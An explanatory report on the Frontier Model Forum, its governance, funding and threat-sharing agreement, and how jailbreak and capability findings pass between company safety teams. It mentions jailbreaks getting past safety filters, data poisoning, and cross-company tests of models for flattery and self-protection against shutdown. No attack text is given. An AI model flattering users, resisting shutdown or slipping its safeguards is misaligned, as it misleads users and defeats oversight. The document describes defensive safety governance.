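# Cross-company AI safety forums and their relation to internal safety teams

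## What cross-company safety forums and internal safety teams are

A cross-company safety forum is a standing arrangement through which competing AI developers share safety information or agree on safety practices. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An internal safety team is a company's own staff who test models, build safeguards, track misuse or review risk before the company decides what to do with a model. Forums depend on these teams' expertise and pass findings back to them, but only the company can decide to train, release or withdraw a model.

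"Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. For membership, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. A company roughly a year behind the leader can therefore still qualify. The forum chose this looser definition to bring in more firms that could contribute to its work.

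### Kinds of joint arrangement

Rival developers work together on safety through standing industry bodies, direct arrangements between two companies, wider industry alliances and groups that a government convenes.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the standing industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023. The founders promised safety research, best practices, knowledge sharing with governments and others, and support for applications in fields such as climate change and cancer detection (Anthropic, 2023). The FMF has since dropped that last aim from its list of mandates and concentrates on severe risks to public safety, chiefly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyber attacks. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page. The FMF required both to show that they were building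 or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. Members' fees fund the FMF, and a board of their representatives oversees it.

Because it is permanent, the FMF can maintain working groups and a legal agreement on information sharing, which its members signed in March 2025. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* carried a report that the three companies were using the FMF to exchange information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on another company's outputs at scale and in violation of that company's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part.

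Two developers can also work together directly. In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's models for tendencies such as flattering the user, protecting themselves from shutdown and helping with misuse. OpenAI (2025) described the exchange as the first of its kind. It was a single pilot, not a standing forum, but it required the consent of only two companies.

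Wider industry alliances have many more members. The Partnership on AI, which the FMF's founders said in 2023 they hoped to support, brings companies together with academic and civil-society groups. This broad membership is useful for developing general guidance but poorly suited to sharing secrets, because a company is unlikely to describe an unrepaired weakness in its product to such a large and mixed group.

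Governments also convene groups. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, they are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. All the signatories except xAI and Nvidia belong to the FMF. Two other FMF members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The kinds of arrangement also overlap, since the FMF joined the US government's AI Safety Institute consortium as a founding member in February 2024.

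A second standing body may follow. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that people familiar with the plan hoped the body would launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

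Companies sometimes act together without a forum. For example, the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption currently in use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then joined five other technology companies in a public statement urging organisations to adopt newer encryption standards.

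### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

Sharing information between companies is different from reporting an incident to a government, though people who write about AI safety often treat them as the same thing. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, a reproducible technique for getting past a model's safeguards. If she describes it to her counterparts at rival companies so that they can fix the same weakness, she is sharing information. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak in an attack that meets a legal definition of an incident, her company must notify the authority named in the law, which is incident reporting. The engineers who meanwhile shut out the attacker and repair the safeguard are carrying out incident response.

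The comparison below follows the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| **Direction** | Among several parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
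| **Purpose** | Joint learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety across the field | Containment and repair |
| **Actors** | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The FMF wants to keep sharing separate from reporting because sharing is voluntary and depends on trust. A company will share less if it expects the information to trigger a duty to report, or to help a competitor or a plaintiff. This matters especially for near misses and odd signals, since many will never meet a legal definition of an incident and a voluntary channel may be the only way for other companies to learn of them.

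That reasoning is plausible, but the FMF has an interest in it because its members would have to file the reports. The FMF recommends precise definitions of a reportable event and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and both would also lighten its members' burden. Sharing cannot replace reporting, because if forum members keep news of an incident among themselves, a public authority that might have acted on it will not find out.

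### The safety hierarchy inside a company

Within a company, evidence of risk moves up a safety hierarchy, the chain of people who make the company's decisions about it. Companies name and arrange the levels differently, but a typical hierarchy has four levels. Safety teams run the tests and build the safeguards. A review group from safety and other departments, such as security, law and product, examines the teams' evidence and makes a recommendation. A responsible executive then decides. Above the executive, a board committee receives reports, asks questions and, in some companies, can reverse the decision.

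A company's frontier safety framework is its published set of rules for this process. In it, the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For instance, a company might set one at the point where a model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company may still release a model that reaches the threshold, but its own rules require it to strengthen its protections first.

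At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including all six FMF members, jointly agreed to develop and publish such frameworks if they had not already done so, as Jack Benjamin reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*. The FMF then published papers on what a framework should contain, where thresholds might lie and how to test for them. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its executive director, Chris Meserole, credits the organisation with "a key role in pioneering" frameworks. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, and the FMF issued its first paper on their components only in November 2024, so at least some of the influence ran from the companies to the forum. Each company still writes its own framework and judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

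### Advice, information and decision rights

A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release. Advice is a recommendation that its recipient may reject. Information may change what its recipient believes about a model but contains no recommendation. A hypothetical release shows how each works.

A company called Marlow is training a new model. Months before the planned launch, its safety team begins a frontier capability assessment, which the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) defines as a procedure for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. The team takes much of its method from FMF papers. Marlow's testers skip one recommended step because it fits their product poorly. Since the papers are advice, the testers don't have to explain this to anyone outside the company.

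The tests show that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in common business software with little human help. The team concludes that the model has reached the cyber threshold in Marlow's framework, so under its own rules the company may not launch it without a filter that blocks requests for attacks. Marlow's engineers build a filter that withstands every method they know for getting around it.

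Then a rival company's safety team sends a jailbreak through the FMF's channel, with a note that it defeats a filter designed much like Marlow's. The rival shares this information without recommending anything, and it does not know when Marlow plans to launch. Marlow's testers try the jailbreak, and it defeats their filter too.

To judge how serious the problem is, they use the method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, whose first version was open for public comment until 21 December 2026. They score how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily an attacker could discover and use the technique. The combined rating is high. The FMF is again giving advice, this time on which weaknesses to repair first. The rating does not determine whether Marlow may launch, and the FMF is still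 testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings with the method.

Marlow's safety team recommends a month's delay. In the review group, product managers object that a competitor will launch in two weeks, and the group settles on a two-week delay and a repaired filter. The responsible executive insists on the repair but cuts the delay to ten days and limits the first release to a small set of customers. She reports to the board committee, which lets her decision stand but asks for another test after launch.

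The safety team had no more power to stop the launch than the FMF did. Its members worked inside the company, knew the model well and had a place in the process, but they could only advise the executive. She and the board committee had the right to decide. The rival's message still changed the launch, because everyone at Marlow learned from it that a filter they had believed to be sound was broken.

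An outside authority can come much closer to holding a decision right. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wrote to staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this the clearest sign so far that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. The FMF has no comparable power over its members. Even the signatories of the White House accord agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety.

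A forum can change what a company does, even when the company keeps the right to make every decision, by telling it about problems it would otherwise miss. Marlow's executive would not knowingly launch with a broken filter, and she knew it was broken only because a rival had sent the warning. A sceptic would say that a company adopts only the advice it already agreed with and drops the rest when a competitor is about to launch, and the executive did shorten the delay for that reason. It is harder to establish whether real companies behave this way. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing under its agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms, but it names no firm or model to support this. Stronger evidence would be a release that a company delayed, restricted or abandoned because of something its safety team learned through a forum.

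## Who governs the Frontier Model Forum and what powers it has

The FMF's six member companies fund it and fill its board. The FMF can convene experts, publish guidance, run a channel for sharing information about threats and award research grants. Nothing in its published rules lets it inspect or fine a member or block a model's release.

### Legal form and the policy against lobbying

The Frontier Model Forum is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar associations. Such a body serves the common interests of an industry and may not pass its earnings to private owners. Unlike a charity registered under section 501(c)(3), it faces no restriction on how much it may lobby. The Forum states that it does not lobby, but this is its own policy, which its board could presumably drop.

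Chris Meserole has been executive director since October 2023. Before that, he directed work on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). His testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 gives an idea of what the policy allows. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information before building new ones, and clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. The FMF runs one of those channels, and its members would benefit from the clarification.

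The FMF also sent five written comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026. US lobbying-disclosure law exempts testimony to a congressional committee and answers to public requests for comment, so the FMF can do both and still truthfully say that it does not lobby. The policy rules out private pressure on legislators but leaves the FMF plenty of room to influence what governments do. Members' own policy staff can still lobby for their companies.

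### The board

In its annual report for the financial years 2024 and 2025, the Frontier Model Forum lists these board members:

| Company | Board member | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
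| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six representatives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, work in policy or public affairs. Microsoft sent its head of responsible AI. The title of Amazon's representative refers to neither policy nor safety. None of the six titles indicates that its holder runs a team that tests models or builds safeguards.

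Most of the FMF's board members are policy heads, whose job includes presenting their company favourably to governments. A safety team that wanted the FMF to publish something embarrassing to its employer would therefore have few natural allies on the board. Policy heads may still know the test results well, and senior policy staff may get a chief executive's attention more easily than an engineer would. The FMF's technical work takes place in working groups, where members' specialists sit with outside experts.

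The FMF has announced no change to the board since. When it released its jailbreak rating framework in autumn 2026, Larter, Crampton and Baker, in much the same jobs as before, made statements for their companies. Hart Rossman, a vice president of security at Amazon Web Services, spoke for Amazon, and Sarah Heck, head of public affairs, spoke for Anthropic. The FMF published no statement from Meta and gave no reason. These statements endorsed a publication, so a new name among the speakers is not evidence that the board changed.

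### Revenue and the AI Safety Fund

The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members had provided all of the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each would have paid about $500,000. Programmes rose from 55% to 61% of spending, and administration fell from 42% to 35%.

This budget is enough for meetings, papers and a small secretariat, but not for independent testing of every frontier model. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test models before release. He wrote that funding "would need to be substantial", mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing power, according to The Straits Times.

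The AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers, is larger than the FMF's annual budget. The FMF's four founding companies announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from themselves, the philanthropists Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The FMF now describes it as a $12 million initiative. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. A second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11, which is more than the FMF's operating revenue for that financial year. Meserole puts total grants at over $10 million. The two rounds add up to a little over $9.2 million, and other direct grants may account for the rest.

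Some of the money has paid for tools that internal safety teams can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that combine text with images such as micrographs. It measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virology lab work. Safety teams, regulators and academics can obtain it. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons for a similar purpose. At the time of the annual report, it had not yet released them because reviewers were still considering whether publication would spread dangerous knowledge.

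The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that it was winding down. The FMF then took over, so an industry body now manages money for research into the dangers of its members' products. Researchers who hope for a second grant have some reason to avoid offending those members, even if the FMF awards grants fairly. The FMF plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

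### What a company must show to become a member

A September 2024 copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three broad criteria for joining: frontier capability, a record of safety and a commitment to contribute. To meet the capability criterion, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The commitment to contribute requires it to take part in workshops and other activities and support the FMF's safety work financially for at least three years.

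To meet the safety criterion, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. It must also provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

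The requirement about delay matters most for the relation between the forum and its members' safety teams. The FMF cannot stop a release itself, but it requires every member to have a means of doing so. This is sensible because a warning from a rival is useless to a company that launches regardless of what its testers find. By admitting only companies that can delay a launch, the FMF makes it more likely that the information it circulates will reach someone able to act on it.

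The requirement is a weak safeguard, though. A company can satisfy it with a review process that has never delayed anything, since the FMF asks only that the process "may" do so. The requirement covers deployment but not the decision to begin or continue training. It also does not specify who must hold the power, so a review group might qualify even if an executive can overrule its advice. Members must publish their risk guidelines, but they have to give evidence about the review process only to the FMF, so outsiders cannot judge how good that evidence was. The FMF has described no procedure for checking again after a company has joined.

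Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) meet its requirement to publish guidelines. According to the FMF's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has issued a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks are weaker evidence that a company can stop a release. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, covered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and "clear decision authority". Four of these companies belong to the FMF. If a framework leaves unclear who may stop a release, a company could meet the FMF's requirement and still have nobody who will use that power under pressure.

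### Refusals, expulsions and the companies outside

There is no public record of the FMF disciplining, refusing or expelling anyone. The latest item about membership on its list of publications and news, up to September 2026, is the admission of Amazon and Meta in May 2024. The lack of a record is weak evidence about refusals, because neither the FMF nor a rejected company would have much reason to announce one. An expulsion would be harder to hide, and Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the FMF had six members, the same six as two years earlier.

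Expulsion would be a weak threat in any case. The expelled company would lose its place in the working groups and the information-sharing agreement, and would suffer some embarrassment. But the others would lose its fees and its knowledge of attacks on its models, which would be a noticeable loss in a body of six.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only major frontier lab outside the FMF in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That description leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which the same article describes as closing in on the frontier. Neither xAI nor the FMF appears to have explained xAI's absence. When the FMF began in July 2023, xAI was new and had no frontier model to show. Two years later it had one, but its safety record would have made an awkward application. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that xAI had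 released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers customarily publish with a new model. xAI said that it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

That obstacle has since shrunk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (31 December 2025) refers to the FMF's best practices as one of its standards, for example its methods for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). So xAI can use the FMF's published guidance without joining. But as a non-member it is not party to the private sharing agreement, so its safety team may not hear of a weakness that all six members already know about. It is unknown whether xAI never applied or the FMF turned it down.

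### The advisory board that did not appear

In their founding announcement of July 2023, the four companies promised that the Frontier Model Forum would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. Fourteen months later, the Forum still said that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 it had removed that passage from the description of its governance. The Forum never announced any appointments to the board and has not explained the change.

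Outsiders still contribute in other ways. Biosafety experts from outside the companies attended working groups every two months, and anyone could comment on the jailbreak rating framework, though the FMF reviews those comments in consultation with its members. An advisory board could not have made decisions either. But board members would have had a stronger position than the outsiders now involved, because they could have seen the FMF's plans early, objected to them and resigned in public if the companies ignored the objection.

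### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer. The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities, which gave each company an interest in how the others ran their reactors.

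Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each American nuclear plant. The team spends days on site, watching operators work and comparing what they see with INPO's standards, and INPO then rates the plant. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run utility has to face peers who know it is badly run. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise what a utility pays.

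Rees argues that INPO's influence owes much to the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to shut reactors, which INPO cannot do itself. He describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and in 1988 the company's chairman and president both left.

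The FMF lacks most of these mechanisms. It does not inspect or rate its members, and no insurer uses its opinion to set a developer's premiums. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight. Developers may therefore have begun to fear that one company's failure will bring restrictions on all. But the government has not tied such interventions to any FMF standard, which a regulator would have to do to strengthen the FMF as the NRC strengthened INPO.

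The comparison also has limits that better rules would not remove. When INPO began, most utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes with each other without losing business. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector would need to see their most valuable secrets. Reactor designs also change slowly, and engineers have studied their dangers for decades. A model evaluator may face a new system every few months and have no reliable way to tell how dangerous it is.

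### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care is a more discouraging precedent. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies feared heavier regulation and further loss of public trust. In 1989 their American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began requiring members to adopt Responsible Care, a code covering pollution, process safety, transport and related matters. At first the association had no outside inspectors to check compliance and did not punish companies that fell short.

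In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the federal government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. This let them examine separately whether members had become cleaner and whether they had done so faster than companies outside the programme. The association's own figures did not separate these questions.

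Members had become cleaner, but so had the rest of the industry. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining sped up a firm's improvement, and in some of their estimates members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that joined also tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving others to pay for improvements.

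The study was observational, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not capture. It also measured routine emissions, and a programme that failed to reduce those might still have prevented accidents. The association later reached a conclusion similar to King and Lenox's and required members to be certified by outside auditors.

The FMF has six members, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had well over a hundred, so a company that contributes nothing will be easier to notice. The FMF also screens companies for a record of safety, whereas chemical companies entered Responsible Care by joining a trade association, which they did for many other reasons. But the law required chemical companies to report their emissions, so King and Lenox could find out that the programme was not working even though the association had not told them. Nobody keeps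 a comparable public record of how much risk each AI developer creates, so researchers would struggle to detect whether FMF members were improving no faster than other developers.

### The case for a small body run by its members, and the case against

The main argument for the present arrangement is that companies will share confidential information with a body they control. If the FMF could punish members, it would need evidence against them. The best source would be the information they now volunteer, so their lawyers would soon advise them to volunteer less. A small group can also move quickly. Meserole argued before Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The FMF has been productive for its size, with 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in its first three years, and xAI's use of its guidance suggests that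 these papers also reach companies that aren't members.

Critics reply that voluntary guidance will fail when it becomes expensive to follow. Soon after the FMF launched, the technology news site Futurism judged it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines, sanctions or prosecutions. In September 2026 the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He was writing about the big labs' wider role in setting rules, but the charge could also apply to the FMF, whose members choose the entry criteria and fill every seat on the board.

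The argument from candour justifies keeping the FMF's threat channel separate from any body that punishes companies, but it doesn't justify excluding outsiders from the FMF's governance or never checking whether members still have the review processes they described when they joined. INPO inspected its members and kept its ratings from the public, yet the ratings still influenced executives. The FMF could ask a few trusted assessors to examine each member's power to delay a release, then show the results to all six chief executives. That would cost little and need no new law. It would also expose members to criticism from their closest rivals, which may be why they have not tried it.

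Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The three companies have also considered letting it test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Hassabis's original proposal went further, with independent technical experts holding most of the board seats. He expected that once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

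The companies first wanted federal oversight of the new body, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They have not said how the body would enforce its standards. They modelled it on FINRA, the body for American brokers, which works under a federal regulator and can fine firms and bar people from the trade.

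The companies have not explained why they would build a new body instead of strengthening the FMF. Disagreement among the FMF's members may be part of the reason. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and believes each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta has a seat on the board that would have to approve a plan to give the FMF power over its members.

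## How threat information passes from one company's safety team to another's

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier models. The FMF had spent the previous year working out with members' technical experts and lawyers what rivals could tell each other and what legal protection they would need, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. In June 2026 Meserole told Congress it was a "side agreement" to which all six members were party. The phrase suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership, which might make it easier for a company outside the FMF to sign.

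### What members may share

The FMF has not published the agreement, but its summaries list three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

A vulnerability is a weakness that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The FMF's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images altered to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).

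Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. FMF members may tell each other who is attacking, how the attackers get in and what traces they leave. Read strictly, this definition covers a group that tries to steal a model but not a fraudster who writes scam messages from an ordinary account without bypassing any safeguard. The FMF has not explained how strictly its members read the definition.

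Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously. Companies are probably most hesitant to share information in this category. If a developer warns its rivals that its unreleased model can plan a break-in across an entire corporate network, they learn to test their own models for the same skill, but they also learn how good its next product will be.

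Bias, privacy and ordinary consumer harms fall outside the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that build defences against a particular risk, and that those teams receive only information they can use. If the channel were broader, teams might miss an urgent warning among more reports than they have time to read.

### What a recipient may do with the information

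The agreement also restricts what a company may do with information it receives from other members. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted purposes, called covered uses, in its May 2026 brief.

| Covered use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| **Threat detection and security** | Improve its detection of threats, and build profiles of attackers and lists of the traces they leave |
| **Safe development of models** | Change how it trains models for safety, for example by generating artificial examples that close a known gap |
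| **Incident response** | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| **Model evaluations** | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises that look for safety and security risks |
| **Safeguards** | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| **Safety research** | Advance research on responsible development and on independent evaluation |
| **Safety guidance development** | Write internal policies, governance rules and compliance procedures on safety and security |
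| **Monitoring and detection systems** | Watch for odd behaviour, unauthorised access and possible misuse |
| **Vulnerability assessments** | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

These limits let a recipient's safety team act on a finding but bar its product team from exploiting it. Suppose a company reports that its new model has become much better at finding flaws in software, and explains which kind of task revealed this. A rival's safety team may add that kind of task to its own tests. The rival's product managers may not use the report to decide which features to build next, and its sales staff may not tell customers about the other company's problem. Without these limits, a company that warned its competitors would also be helping them compete against it.

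Safety use is harder to separate from product use when the same work serves both. Training examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions more precisely may also stop it from refusing harmless ones, which customers will like. The agreement presumably allows this side benefit, since the purpose was safety. But an engineer who moves from the safety team to the product team will still remember what she read, and the FMF has not described any audit that would show whether she used it.

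The separation is also hard to maintain near the top of a company. A safety team and a product team can work from different documents, but the responsible executive decides on both safety and commercial matters. If she learns from a safety briefing that a rival's next model has a new capability, she is supposed to ignore that when she sets her own launch date. Companies could reduce the problem by telling her about the weakness in their own model and leaving out what the warning revealed about the rival.

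The nine covered uses allow a recipient to act on threat information but do not require it to. None refers to releasing or delaying a model, although a delay to repair a filter would presumably count as strengthening safeguards.

### The path of one report

In the hypothetical launch at Marlow, a warning from a rival, here called Tern, showed the company that its filter did not work. The FMF's publications confirm parts of the route such a warning would take, and the rest is inference.

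1. Discovery (documented). A tester at Tern finds a technique that gets past the company's own filter. Tern might also hear of one from an outside researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements, which leave it unclear whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Rivals may therefore hear of it only if the first company tells them.

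2. Legal review (inferred). Members' lawyers helped to define the agreement's scope, but the FMF has not described any check on individual reports. Tern's lawyers would probably ask whether the finding fits one of the three categories, whether the write-up reveals trade secrets and whether it touches on anything that antitrust law discourages rivals from discussing. Tern might also want to repair its own filter first, and Marlow would remain exposed in the meantime.

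3. Submission (partly documented). The FMF has built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure for secure, confidential exchange. Members may send "artifacts" as well as descriptions, which presumably means that Tern can include the prompts themselves. It is unclear whether the report goes to the FMF's staff or straight to other companies, whether all five of them receive it, and whether Tern can leave its name off.

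4. Receipt (partly documented). The FMF's account of the agreement emphasises contact between the teams that build technical defences. Tern's report therefore probably goes to Marlow's safeguards or security staff, and not to the policy executive who represents the company on the FMF's board.

5. Reproduction (inferred). Marlow's testers try the technique on their own model. If it fails, they cannot yet conclude that their filter is sound, because the two companies train their models differently and a small change in wording might be enough to make it work.

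6. Repair (permitted, but otherwise inferred). The covered uses allow Marlow to fix its filter with Tern's information. The FMF has published no rule that requires Marlow to do so or sets a deadline. Developers also disagree about how long a repair should take. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples.

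7. Feedback (inferred). Marlow tells Tern whether the technique worked and what stopped it. This would help Tern, whose own repair may be the weaker of the two. The FMF could hardly claim that sharing has improved members' models unless some of them had reported back, but it has not described any procedure for doing so.

If several reports arrive in the same week, Marlow can use the FMF's jailbreak rating framework to decide which to deal with first, at least for cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, an assessor scores each of the framework's four factors from zero to three. The most important factor, capability gain, is what the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. It limits how far the other three can move the combined rating, which runs from low to critical.

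Because capability gain depends on what the jailbroken model can do, Tern's rating may be wrong for Marlow. A technique that turns a very capable model into a skilled attacker will be much less useful on a weaker model with the same faulty filter. Marlow would have to score the jailbreak again on its own product. The baseline also changes, so a technique that rates highly in 2026 may rate zero two years later, once freely available tools can do as much. The FMF advises against relying on this first version yet.

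Individual companies were working on the same problem before the FMF published its framework. In July 2026, Anthropic released an early draft of its own severity scale for jailbreaks. It had been developing the scale with the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving security specialists access to advanced models.

### What members have shared so far

Some exchanges took place before the agreement. The FMF arranged briefings on the main lessons of members' publications, including several jailbreaks Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. The FMF says it "facilitated responsible notification of researcher counterparts in other firms". Such briefings are presumably meant to let other companies check their own models before a technique becomes public, although the FMF gave no dates that would show how much warning they had.

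The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published on 16 February 2026, is the fullest account of the first year under the agreement. The FMF reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but it gave no example of information about a dangerous capability.

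Members have also used the agreement to collaborate on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate or a dangerous user. For example, a question about how a virus infects human cells might come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. The FMF and its members produced guidance on how models should answer such requests in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the answers. This may be more useful than sharing individual jailbreaks, because every developer faces the problem constantly and no company can learn from its own users what other companies allow. The FMF planned to release more about these materials later in 2026. Its list of publications up to September has no title on the subject, but the FMF also said it would share some resources only privately because they were too sensitive to publish.

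In February the FMF claimed only that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve their models. By May it was claiming concrete improvements across member firms, but it did not explain what had happened since February to justify the stronger claim.

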